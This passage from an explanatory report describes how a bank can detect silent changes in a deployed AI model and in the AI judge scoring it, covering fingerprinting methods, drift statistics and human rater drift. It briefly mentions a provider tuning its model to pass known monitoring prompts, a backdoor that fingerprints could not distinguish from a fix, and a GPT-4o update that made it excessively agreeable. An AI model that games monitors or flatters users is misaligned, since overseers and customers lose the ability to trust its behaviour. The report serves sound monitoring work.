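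Notre Dame is right that an operator has to deal with rising errors whatever their cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. New enrolment pictures are a poor remedy for unstable lighting, because the lighting may change again. The evidence favours NIST's view that the iris itself does not deteriorate quickly. None of the quantified objections comes anywhere near showing that a change of 0.003 a decade is a practical problem. According to Identity Week's *Iris aging pitfalls in studying big data from operational scenarios* (2016), Ortiz and Bowyer were by then arguing that the border data had too many uncontrolled factors for anyone to attribute a trend to a single cause.

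### Four classes of change

Tabassi and colleagues proposed four classes of change over time to separate changes in the iris from other changes. They developed the classes for biometrics, but the same classes also suit a deployed AI model. The table applies them to the bank's assistant.

| Class | Biometric example | Example for the bank's assistant | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the measuring system | An infrared lamp fails in an iris camera | The test script starts cutting off answers after 100 words | Repair the script and repeat the test |
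| B: temporary and personal | A scarf covers part of the face | For two weeks in December, the assistant has instructions to mention a savings offer | Remove the instructions and repeat the test |
| C: permanent, but outside the trait | Arthritis stops a finger from lying flat | The provider moves the same weights to new chips, and the wording of answers shifts slightly | Confirm that the weights are the same, then take a new fingerprint |
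| D: in the trait itself | A child's finger grows | The provider retrains the model | Evaluate it as a new model and keep the old records |

Class A also includes an AI judge that has become stricter. A lower pass rate doesn't by itself reveal the class.

In the table, the model's "trait" is its weights, but an overseer who approved a whole installation might put the new chips in class D. Changes to the same feature can belong in different classes. A change in room lighting that narrows everyone's pupils belongs in class A, while Tabassi and colleagues put the lifelong shrinkage of the pupil in class C.

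NIST could recognise class D partly by its pattern over time, because a healthy iris should change slowly and in one direction. That test doesn't work for AI, because a provider can replace the weights overnight and restore the old ones a week later. The bank has to rule out the other classes by checking its script, its instructions and the provider's record of changes.

### Cancelling out a bad day

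Researchers can remove some measurement effects without knowing what caused them. Harvey, Campbell and Adler did this for fingerprints in *Characterization of biometric template aging*. They ran four rounds between 2006 and 2013, each with two visits about two weeks apart. About 200 people took part in each round, and more than 70 took part in all four. At every visit, people enrolled and also gave fresh prints for checking, so the researchers could compare the templates from each visit with the prints from every visit, including earlier ones.

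They assumed that each visit has two biases of its own. One raises or lowers the scores of all templates made that day, and the other does the same for all fresh prints. Dry air, a new operator or a scratched scanner could cause either. Here are invented average scores for two visits seven years apart:

| | Fresh print from visit 1 | Fresh print from visit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Template from visit 1 | 103 | 88 |
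| Template from visit 2 | 90 | 87 |

The obvious comparison is between 103 and 88, which suggests that ageing cost 15 points. But the scores from visit 2 are low even when the template is only minutes old, so something was wrong that day. Harvey and colleagues' calculation uses all four numbers:

change due to ageing = ½(88 + 90) − ½(103 + 87) = 89 − 95 = −6

The first average contains the two comparisons across seven years, and the second contains the two same-day comparisons. Each visit's template bias and fresh-print bias appear once in each average, so they cancel when one average is subtracted from the other and don't need to be estimated separately. The remaining difference is a loss of 6 points.

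Harvey, Campbell and colleagues, in *Biometric Permanence*, tested the method on simulated scores with a known amount of ageing. When they added visit biases, the ordinary calculation's estimates scattered widely around the true curve, while the new method's estimates stayed much closer to it.

Harvey and colleagues found ageing with eight of ten scanners when they tested real fingers. They held the false match rate constant and compared correct acceptances after seven years with those on the day of enrolment. With the eight scanners, correct acceptances after seven years were between 92.4 and 99.5 per cent of the original number. The other two showed no loss because their scores for the same finger and for different fingers were so far apart that there were almost no errors. Harvey and colleagues therefore describe ageing as a property of the whole biometric system, not of the finger alone.

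The method assumes that an old template and a new print score the same, on average, as a new template and an old print. This might be false if, for example, the matching software tolerates ridge details that disappear but not ones that appear. The method also assumes that biases simply add to the score, which is false if a scanner's scores are already at their maximum.

It would not have solved the Notre Dame problem either. Suppose pupils are wide at visit 1 and narrow at visit 2. Both same-day comparisons match well and both comparisons across time match badly, so the formula counts the whole effect of the pupils as ageing. The effect comes from the difference between the two visits, so it can't be described as a bias in either visit alone. *Biometric Permanence* mentions that a fuller model would include a term for each pair of visits, but leaves that term out. Researchers still have to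 measure factors such as pupil size and correct for them separately.

An AI overseer can copy the basic design by collecting two sets of outputs at every check. The overseer can then compare the difference between same-day sets with the differences across dates.

### What to record

Tabassi and colleagues end their report with advice on measuring ageing, most of which also applies to AI. They recommend studying match scores before error rates, because slow ageing changes the scores long before it causes a rejection. Suppose the bank's judge gives marks out of ten and passes anything above six. If typical marks fall from nine to seven, the pass rate may barely move, and a log that records only "pass" or "fail" would miss the decline.

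They also advise plotting each person's scores separately and treating averages with caution. In the Notre Dame pictures, a small number of people produced most of the false non-matches. For the bank, that means charting each test question as well as each topic.

Anything else that might affect the scores should be charted by calendar date as well as by time since enrolment. The Notre Dame researchers would have seen that 2010 was unusual if they had charted pupil size by date. For the bank, the useful dates include when the assistant's instructions, the judge, the test script and the pass mark changed. The border agency had lowered its acceptance threshold from about 0.28 to 0.27 as more people enrolled, which by itself would have made later scores look better. NIST could correct for this by discarding every score above 0.27, but only because the agency knew what the threshold had been.

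Failures need to stay in the log, even though Tabassi and colleagues recommend leaving outright failures, such as a picture of a closed eye, out of an analysis of the iris itself. An analyst can exclude logged failures later but can't recover any that the system never saved.

AI systems can easily repeat the border system's omission. Suppose the bank's software checks each answer's format, gives the model up to three attempts to pass, and saves only the answer that passes. If the share of attempts that fail rises from 5 to 20 per cent, and the attempts are independent, customers still get a usable answer 99.2 per cent of the time, down from 99.99. The saved answers would not show that the model now fails four times as often. Saving every attempt, with its number and score, would show the change on the first day.

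## How is a change in a deployed AI model detected, and when must its fingerprint be retaken?

The bank can tell from a log of failed attempts that something went wrong, but not whether the provider changed the model. To detect a change, it needs a fingerprint of the model and must know how much two fingerprints of an unchanged model normally differ. Three methods published between December 2025 and March 2026 can detect small changes, and the cheapest costs about 14 cents a year. After an alarm, the overseer should find out what changed before taking a new fingerprint.

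### Why the model behind a name changes

A provider can change an AI model without changing its name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, traced ten documented releases behind the single name "deepseek-chat" over nineteen months. They list changes to the weights and their quantization, the hidden system prompt, the safety filters, the routing of requests and the amount of computing each answer gets. A provider's chat app and its API, the interface that customers' software uses, may also run different versions under one name.

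A model name that includes a date, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, doesn't fix the whole configuration behind it. OpenAI's older interface returns a code with each answer, which is supposed to identify the server configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 11,600 of these codes for each of six model names over two months, always with the same prompt, settings and account. Requests to the steadiest dated name returned 37 different codes, and requests to another returned 163. A new code doesn't prove that the answers changed.

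Outsiders can rarely check which model a provider is running. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of nine providers let them confirm that the deployed model was the one in its published safety evaluations. Such a check is technically feasible, because the hosting company Replicate already labels each deployment with a hash, a code computed from its contents.

Researchers have therefore measured behaviour from outside. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted measurably over several months, as Leshin and colleagues recount. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that this approach takes thousands of queries, and that the versions compared were publicly known to be different. A later project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days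 because it cost $5 a day.

### Faults that the provider's own tests missed

Between August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded answers from Anthropic's Claude models. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

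One bug affected a small percentage of requests to Sonnet 4 from 5 August and worsened from 29 August until 4 September, according to the status report that Willison (2025) reproduces in *Anthropic status*. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went wrong at the peak.

Intermittent faults are also hard to detect with a fingerprint. If a bug affects 1 per cent of requests, a sample of ten answers has only about a 10 per cent chance of including a bad one. If it affects 16 per cent, the chance is about 83 per cent.

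A different kind of fault appeared in March and April 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and the company had added an instruction to the system prompt to keep answers short. Anthropic's tests did not at first reproduce the problems users reported, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3 per cent drop from the prompt change.

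None of this affected the API, so a fingerprint taken there would have matched throughout. The bank should therefore send its test prompts through its own assistant, with all the usual instructions in place, as well as directly to the provider.

### Hardware noise sets the floor

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the system picks each next token. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time.

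An unchanged model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can therefore change a sum. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes (1000 + 4) + 4 as 1000, because each 4 disappears in rounding, but it computes 1000 + (4 + 4) as 1010. The chips that run language models add up long lists of numbers, in an order that depends on the type of chip and on how many requests it is processing at once. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) explains that these rounding differences can change the chosen token when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied.

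*MarginGate* (2026) found that changing only the number of requests processed together altered between 0.3 and 1.3 per cent of tokens in five open models. If each token independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of changing, a 200-token answer has a 37 per cent chance of coming out the same (0.995²⁰⁰), so a check for identical text would raise a false alarm more often than not.

The newer methods compare sets of answers instead. Larger samples average out noise whose distribution stays the same from week to week, but they don't help if the provider moves requests between different kinds of chip, because the average then shifts. An overseer who doesn't count hardware changes as model changes has to set the alarm threshold above those shifts, and will miss any model change that causes a smaller shift.

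The standard template for the Llama 3.2 models inserts the date into the system prompt, and a change of date can look like hardware noise. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests that continued past midnight, up to 37.6 per cent of prompts seemed to give different results on different chips, so they held the date constant.

### Tracking the probabilities of output tokens

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary before picking one. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Logprob tracking, a method from Chauvin and colleagues, sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and stores the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely candidates. These values vary between requests, so the fingerprint is a set of repeated readings.

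To compare two sets, the software averages the readings for each candidate token and takes the mean absolute difference:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*āᵢ* − *b̄ᵢ*|

Here *n* is the number of candidate tokens, and *āᵢ* and *b̄ᵢ* are token *i*'s averages in the two sets. Suppose three candidates averaged −0.40, −1.60 and −3.00 in January, and −0.55, −1.35 and −3.20 in June. The absolute differences are 0.15, 0.25 and 0.20, so *S* is 0.20.

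A permutation test shows whether an *S* of 0.20 is large. The software pools all the readings, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates *S*, then repeats this many times. If only 3 in 1,000 random splits produce an *S* of 0.20 or more, noise is an unlikely explanation.

Chauvin and colleagues tested this on 290 altered versions of five small open models, with ten readings on each side of the comparison. The AUROC, here the chance that an altered model gives a larger *S* than the original compared with itself, was 0.92. The test could detect a single step of fine-tuning (further training) on one conversation, or the removal of about a thousandth of the weights. It did worse with LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning. In one model, a LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary fine-tuning step.

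One request an hour costs $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Two earlier methods, which compare longer answers or test scores, would cost $146 and $332. The main limitation is that only 23 per cent of the endpoints Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

They also followed 189 live endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. No provider confirmed any of them, so the false alarm rate on live services is unknown. Two providers they contacted didn't reply, and two others declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

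To limit false alarms, they counted a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means a typical candidate's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7. The live survey was therefore much less sensitive than the laboratory test, and probably missed many changes the laboratory test could detect. It also compared each day's readings with the previous day's, so a change spread over several weeks might never have triggered an alarm.

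### Inputs on the edge between two answers

Most APIs return only text. For these, Chauvin and colleagues developed B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), which looks for "border inputs", inputs for which the two most likely next tokens are tied or nearly tied.

At temperature *T*, the odds between two tokens are e^(gap/*T*), where the gap is the difference between the scores the model gives them. Suppose two tokens are exactly tied, and a small update then puts one ahead by 0.01:

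| Temperature | Favoured token's share before the update | Share after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.2% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% |

The bank would need more than 100,000 answers to detect the update at a temperature of 1, but only a handful at 0.001. An input for which one token is clearly the most likely is useless at low temperature, because the model gives that token both before and after a small update. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from almost any small change grows without limit for inputs whose most likely tokens are tied, and vanishes for all others.

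Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and hardware noise make many near-ties behave like ties. B3IT therefore depends on the same noise that hampers other methods. If a provider adopted the reproducible arithmetic that Cooper and colleagues propose, near-tied inputs might stop alternating at temperature zero. A changed answer would then by itself be strong evidence that the model had changed.

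To take a fingerprint, the software sends very short random inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It stores five of these inputs with 50 answers to each. At every later check, it sends each of the five inputs three more times.

The simplest test raises an alarm if a token appears in one set of answers and not in the other. If an unchanged model picks evenly among *k* tokens, the probability of a false alarm is at most

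*k*(1 − 1/*k*)^*n*₁ + *k*(1 − 1/*k*)^*n*₂

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of old and new answers. With two tokens, 50 old answers and three new ones, this comes to 25 per cent. Nearly all of it is due to the three new answers, which will agree by chance a quarter of the time, like three tosses of a coin. One input is plainly not enough. With five evenly balanced inputs, the chance that all of them give three matching answers is about 1 in 1,000, which would still mean about nine false alarms a year from hourly checks. Chauvin and colleagues average the size of the shift over all five inputs, so they can choose a threshold.

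B3IT detected changes to nine small open models with an AUROC of 0.90, and 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best alternative that also uses only text cost $67 a year for an AUROC of 0.88.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another twice its size. This match gives B3IT better confirmation than logprob tracking has, but the swap was too large to show much about how well B3IT detects small changes on live services.

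They counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. This rule reduces false alarms but excludes short faults. For example, Willison reports that bugs affected two Claude Opus models for 56.5 hours.

### A fixed set of ordinary prompts

The Stability Monitor of Leshin and colleagues uses the same prompts for every model. As described earlier, it sends 800 short requests and turns the responses into clouds of points. It compares the clouds by their energy distance:

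2 × (average distance between a January point and a June point) − (average distance between two January points) − (average distance between two June points)

In a simple case, each response is a single number. January's responses are 1 and 3, and June's are 5 and 7. The distances between January's and June's responses are 4, 6, 2 and 4, which average 4, and the two responses within each month are 2 apart. The energy distance is 2 × 4 − 2 − 2 = 4. For large samples from an unchanged model, it should be close to zero. The software adds up the results for all the prompts and applies a permutation test.

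Stability Monitor then combines the evidence from successive checks using "e-values", which work like a gambler's winnings from betting that the model has changed. In the standard theory, if the model hasn't changed, a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching $100, however many bets they place. Frequent checks therefore don't produce a stream of false alarms, while small differences that persist can still build up until they trigger an alarm.

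But every check compares against the same baseline fingerprint, so an unrepresentative baseline can make all later fingerprints look different. This weakens the theoretical guarantee, and Leshin and colleagues don't report a measured false alarm rate.

In controlled tests of Stability Monitor, each change to the model family, version, serving software or quantization triggered an alarm at the next hourly fingerprint. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect. The tests didn't include small amounts of fine-tuning, so they don't show whether Stability Monitor is as sensitive as the other two methods.

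A test on live services followed a version of the Kimi-K2 model at several hosts in November 2025. It found no changes at Moonshot, the model's developer, but nearly every fingerprint at another host, DeepInfra, triggered an alarm. In December a third host, Parasail, confirmed that an alarm had coincided with a switch to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but many overseers wouldn't count a hardware switch as a change of model.

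Leshin and colleagues give no cost in dollars. Taking a fingerprint every four hours requires about 1.75 million requests a year, while hourly checks require about 131,000 with B3IT and 8,760 with logprob tracking. If each request uses ten input tokens and five output tokens, the fingerprints would cost about $160 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

### Recognising a model and noticing a change

A bank that buys a model through a reseller may want to know which model it is getting, and this needs a different kind of fingerprint from the one used to detect a change. Suppose repeated fingerprints of one deployment differ by up to 0.05 on some scale, the same model after light fine-tuning or on other chips differs by 0.10 to 0.20, and two unrelated models differ by at least 0.50. A threshold of 0.35 identifies the model correctly but misses the fine-tuning. Lowering it to 0.07 catches the fine-tuning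 but also rejects the same model when another host runs it on different chips.

Detecting a change and identifying a model also call for different prompts. Border inputs are sensitive to change because one model's top outputs are nearly tied on them, so a small change can alter the answer. But knowing that an input is nearly tied for one model is almost no help in predicting whether it is for another. Identification needs prompts that different models answer differently and that the same model answers in much the same way after minor updates.

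Requests for random choices have some of these properties. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asked 165 models in four languages for random choices such as a number, colour or city. Models differ in which answers they strongly favour, so the shares of each answer can serve as a template. The equal error rate, at which the false match and false non-match rates are the same, was 7.3 per cent with all 40 combinations of task and language, and 10.6 per cent with eight combinations, or about 120 requests.

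The 7.3 per cent figure doesn't include ageing, because Bruckner compared each model with itself by splitting answers collected over the same period into two halves. This resembles a biometric test that takes both samples on one afternoon. Bruckner also compared the same model at different hosts, and 10 of 34 pairs differed by more than the range for unrelated models. Some hosts may have been serving a different model, or their software may have changed the answers a great deal, and the distances alone don't show which.

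Change detectors are a poor substitute for identity checks when a customer buys model access through a reseller. *KBF* (2026) leaves them out of its comparison of identity checks because such a customer has difficulty collecting a stable history of the genuine model. If the reseller was using a cheaper model from the first day, a change detector would record that model as the baseline and never raise an alarm.

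### When to take a new fingerprint

Border inputs need replacing after almost any change they detect. Once an update has broken a tie, the model returns the same token for that input every time, and another small update probably won't change it. A fingerprint that still relies on such inputs looks stable but detects very little. Finding new inputs is cheap, since setup in the live test cost an average of less than half a cent per endpoint. The overseer should also count how many stored inputs still alternate between answers, because a small change may break two ties out of five without setting off an alarm.

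Logprob tracking can still use the letter "x" as its prompt after an update, and only the recorded log probabilities need replacing. Some alarms do not reflect a new model. At one endpoint, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the system splits text into tokens.

A fixed prompt set lasts longer and allows comparisons across several versions and hosts, but it can still lose sensitivity. If a newer model gives the same one-word answer to a prompt every time, the cloud of points shrinks to a single point, and a later update may not move it. The bank should replace such prompts and run the old and new sets side by side for a while so that the two histories overlap.

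A provider could also learn to recognise the prompts and adjust its model to give the old answers. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some prompts, so that others can repeat the check, and keeping a second set private and changing it regularly. If only the answers to the private prompts change, the provider may have adapted its model to the public set.

When a provider rotates requests among many configurations, answers collected in one hour may represent only a few of them, and the next check will raise an alarm even though the provider has changed nothing. Collecting the first fingerprint over several days, at different hours, makes this less likely. If nearly every check still raises an alarm, as at DeepInfra, the bank needs either a higher threshold or a steadier host, because a new fingerprint won't help.

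Stability Monitor automatically replaces its baseline after every alarm, which lets it detect the next change. The bank should still keep the fingerprint of the version it approved and compare each new fingerprint with it. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and the company withdrew the update within four days without changing the model's name. A monitor that kept only the latest baseline could have recorded two changes without showing that the second had restored the original behaviour.

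The bank should adopt a new fingerprint as its standard only after it knows which of the four classes of change described earlier it is dealing with. How often to run scheduled checks when there has been no alarm is a separate question that depends on how serious a missed change would be.

### What an alarm leaves open

None of these methods measures whether a change made the model better, worse or unsafe. A security fix and a hidden backdoor could produce the same value of *S*. The size of the shift is also a poor guide to harm, because new chips can alter many answers harmlessly, while a dangerous new behaviour may appear only in response to a rare request.

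A matching fingerprint does not prove safety either. One-token methods can miss a provider shortening its answers at busy times, because the first token may stay the same. They would also have missed the Claude Code bug that began only after a session had been idle for an hour.

To find the requests most worth reading after an alarm, the bank can compare how the old and new versions respond to a fixed set, if it still has access to the old version or saved its outputs. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which the type of outcome differs, such as answering, declining or passing the customer to a person. Suppose that of the bank's 500 questions, the new version answers 15 that the old one declined, and declines 15 that the old one answered. The refusal rate is unchanged, but the type of outcome differs for 6 per cent of the questions, which gives staff 30 cases to read.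 Some of these changes may be improvements, such as a refusal to help a caller who was impersonating a customer.

The measure doesn't detect changes in content. If an assistant begins to quote the wrong fee, it is still answering, so the type of outcome stays the same. To catch such errors, the bank has to score the answers for correctness, and the judge it uses may also have changed since January.

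## Has the AI system changed, or the judge that scores it?

The drop in the bank's pass rate from 91 to 86 per cent could mean that the assistant's answers got worse or that the AI judge became stricter. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) calls this the "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". The anchor set described earlier can usually show which happened. Human judges need a similar check, because they too can become stricter while the models they judge stay the same.

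A newer judge isn't necessarily stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient, by about 0.3 standard deviations. The newer Gemma model seemed stricter, but on a larger set of proposals the difference could have been due to chance. The newer Mistral model gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score. Upgrading a judge doesn't reliably make it more accurate either. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between a judge and the next larger or later one, and found a clear gain in only two.

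### Re-scoring a frozen set of answers

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a method that runs two checks side by side. The main check monitors the quality of the system's new answers. A cheap judge scores every answer, an expensive judge scores a sample of them, and an alarm sounds if quality falls. The other check uses an anchor set, here 200 old answers with frozen human scores. After every fifth new answer, the software picks an anchor at random and sends it to the expensive judge. Because the anchors don't change, any lasting shift in their scores must come from the expensive judge.

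All scores run from 0 to 1. For each anchor, the software calculates a rescaled gap between the judge's score and the human one:

*g* = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

The gap *g* is 0.5 when the judge and people agree. They don't have to agree, though, because the method compares *g* with a baseline *q*, the average gap when monitoring began. If the judge has always been a little generous, that alone will not trigger an alarm.

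The software keeps a running total of evidence that the judge has become stricter. The total starts at 1, and each check multiplies it:

new total = old total × [1 + *λ*(*q* − *g*)]

Here *λ* is the size of the bet, which the software must choose using only earlier checks. A second total, with *q* and *g* swapped, measures the evidence that the judge has become more lenient.

Suppose the bank's judge agreed with staff on average in January, so *q* is 0.50, and an update makes it mark every answer 0.10 lower. The gap falls by half that amount, to 0.45. With a bet of 1, each check multiplies the evidence by 1 + (0.50 − 0.45) = 1.05. The evidence reaches an alarm threshold of 40 after about 76 checks, because 1.05⁷⁶ is just over 40. With one check per five new answers, that takes 380 answers.

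Real scores vary from one anchor to the next, so the evidence grows more slowly. If the multiplier alternates between 1.25 and 0.85, its average is still 1.05, but two checks together multiply the evidence by only 1.0625. Reaching 40 then takes about 120 checks.

If the judge hasn't changed, the multipliers average exactly 1, so the bets are fair. As with the gambler's winnings described earlier, each total then has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40, however often anyone checks it. A bank that scores answers on two criteria, such as correctness and tone, needs four totals, one for each direction on each criterion. Its chance of a false alarm from the anchors is therefore at most 4 in 40, or 10 per cent.

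Li's rule combines the two alarms into a verdict. Under the rule, the bank waits for a certain number of further answers, called the guard window, before it blames the system.

| Alarm from new answers | Alarm from anchors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | None |
| Yes or no | Yes, before the other alarm or within the guard window after it | Judge |
| Yes | No, or only after the guard window | System |

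### How often was the verdict right?

Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a collection of AI assistants' answers that people have rated on five criteria. Each run was a stream of 1,200 answers, with any change introduced after the 300th. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the verdict was "judge" in all 60 runs. It typically came about 500 answers after the switch. On a second collection, of summaries, the verdict was "judge" in 50 of 60 runs and "none" in the other ten.

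Li points out that this test was easy in one respect. The new judge was slightly more lenient, and the main monitor reacts only to falling scores, so the switch could not have made the system look worse.

A harder test used the same judge with a stricter prompt that reserved the top mark for flawless work. Scores fell on four of the five criteria, by 0.04 to 0.15. With a guard window of 300 answers, the verdict was "judge" in 110 of 120 runs. On the summaries, where the prompt lowered scores more and evidence from the anchors accumulated faster, the verdict was "judge" in all 120 runs.

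In half of those runs the system had also got worse, and Li still counts "judge" as the right verdict. That is reasonable, since nobody should trust a changed judge's scores. But the system may also have got worse when the verdict is "judge", so the bank has to repair or recalibrate the judge and then score the recent answers again.

A verdict of "none" doesn't prove that nothing got worse, either. In another 60 runs on HelpSteer2, only the system got worse, and only on one type of request. The verdict was "system" in 41 runs, "none" in 17 and "judge" in two.

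### Why the anchors have to be faster

Both checks use the expensive judge's scores, so a stricter judge moves both alarms closer to their thresholds. If the main alarm goes off long before the anchor alarm, the rule attributes the change to the system.

Suppose that after the judge is updated, the bank's main monitor raises an alarm after 300 answers, and the anchors raise theirs after 76 checks. With one check every five answers, the anchors' alarm comes after 380 answers, 80 later than the main one, so a guard window of 100 answers is long enough. With one check every 20 answers, it comes after 1,520 answers, and by then the bank may have spent weeks trying to fix an assistant that has nothing wrong with it.

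Li found the same pattern with a simulated judge that scored answers 0.25 lower. The method never attributed the judge's change to the system when it used 200 anchors and a check every five answers, but it did so in 48 of 60 runs with 50 anchors and a check every 20 answers.

Improving the main monitor can therefore make the verdicts worse. In runs with the stricter prompt and a narrow guard window, the share of judge changes wrongly attributed to the AI system rose from 3 to 33 per cent as the main monitor used the expensive judge more. A bank that pays for a more sensitive main monitor also has to pay for more frequent anchor checks.

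Widening the guard window takes fewer resources. Going from 50 to 300 answers cut wrong verdicts from 29 to 10 out of 120. The main drawback is delay. Collecting 300 answers takes under an hour for an assistant that handles 10,000 conversations a day, but six days for one that handles 50.

The whole arrangement costs about 64 per cent as much as having the expensive judge score every answer. The anchors account for less than a third of that cost, not counting the staff time needed to score them initially.

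### Why repeated testing raises false alarms

Many teams use a simpler method to monitor their judge. Each time a new score arrives, they test whether the average of the most recent scores differs from the baseline at the 5 per cent level. When Li ran this rolling test on HelpSteer2 streams in which nothing changed, it raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of them, compared with 3 per cent for the anchor method.

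The 5 per cent applies to a single test. A team that runs 20 independent tests on an unchanged judge has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). Tests on overlapping data are not independent, so the risk grows more slowly, but it keeps growing. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a simulation in which researchers checked their accumulating data up to 100 times, stopping at the first significant result, and got a false positive in 37.6 per cent of studies. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) notes that anyone who continues this way for long enough is certain to get a false positive.

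A rolling window adds to the problem because it drops old scores. Those scores can no longer dilute a run of unusual ones, and each new stretch of data brings a nearly independent chance of an alarm.

The rolling test typically detected the stricter prompt after 138 answers, compared with 370 for the anchor method, but in 16 of 60 runs it raised an alarm before the judge had changed. A team watching the dashboard couldn't tell those alarms from real ones. A more careful classical test, which Li calibrated on unchanged streams, kept false alarms to 8 per cent. However, it detected the more lenient Gemini judge in only 8 per cent of runs, so it was hardly better than chance at detecting small changes.

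*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* explains that a method that stays valid at every moment, such as a running total, is usually less sensitive at any one planned sample size than a test designed for that size alone. The bank should use an ordinary test if it compares January with June only once, but it needs the running total if somebody checks the dashboard every morning.

### People become stricter too

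The bank could replace its AI judge with people, but people's standards can change too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a request and compare answers from two unnamed models, in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). Visitors can prefer either answer, call it a tie, or vote that both are bad. The study covers 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of fixed model versions.

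For the same two models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17 per cent. It rose in each of 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall. But the ranking of the models held steady. In 2024, visitors who chose a winner picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

Anyone who tracked these models one at a time would have wrongly concluded that most were getting worse. Chen and colleagues looked at 18 models with many votes, and 17 of them appeared to decline. On average, the share of "both are bad" votes on a model's pairs rose by 1.40 points a month. When they subtracted the monthly change in that share among pairs that did not include the model, the average rise fell to 0.19 points a month.

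The bank could do the same with a panel of testers. Suppose the testers reject 12 per cent of the assistant's answers in January and 17 per cent in June. They also judge an open model that the bank runs on its own computers and never updates, and they reject 14 per cent of its answers in January and 18 per cent in June. Stricter testers or harder questions then probably account for four percentage points of the assistant's five-point rise, which leaves one point unexplained.

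The reference model should be about as good as the assistant. On Chatbot Arena, rejections rose by 2.12 points a month for pairs of open models and by 1.41 for pairs of dated OpenAI and Anthropic models. If those rates also held over the same months, using weak models to correct a strong model's rejection rate would subtract too much, making the strong model seem to improve by 0.7 points a month even if it hadn't changed.

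The evidence points mostly to visitors becoming pickier, rather than to their requests becoming harder, which would also make unchanged models seem worse. Votes from the same network address became harsher over time, and newcomers who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. The rise was still 1.30 points a month among easy, single-question requests in English. But the data contain only labels for the requests, such as language and difficulty, and not their text, so harder requests could account for part of the rise.

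The correction works either way, because it removes any change that affects all the models equally. It can't show what caused the change.

Chen and colleagues think that people judge each answer against the general standard of AI they have become used to. Models on the site improved so much that one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 per cent against one from May 2023. Even so, visitors rejected both answers about as often at the end of the period (20.6 per cent of votes) as at the beginning (19.4 per cent). Seeing one strong model did not make a visitor harsher on the next vote, which suggests that standards rise gradually.

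A bank that wants to know whether its assistant has changed should therefore ask people to compare answers, not just accept or reject them. Staff could read the assistant's January and June answers to the same question, with the dates removed, and choose the better one. An AI judge can do this too, but it should see each pair in both orders. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, even MiniMax-M2.7, one of their stronger judges, changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts.

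Sometimes the bank should not correct for the rise in the rejection rate. If customers now expect more, the higher rate accurately measures their satisfaction, even though the assistant hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the corrected and uncorrected figures together.

### Can the frozen scores themselves be wrong?

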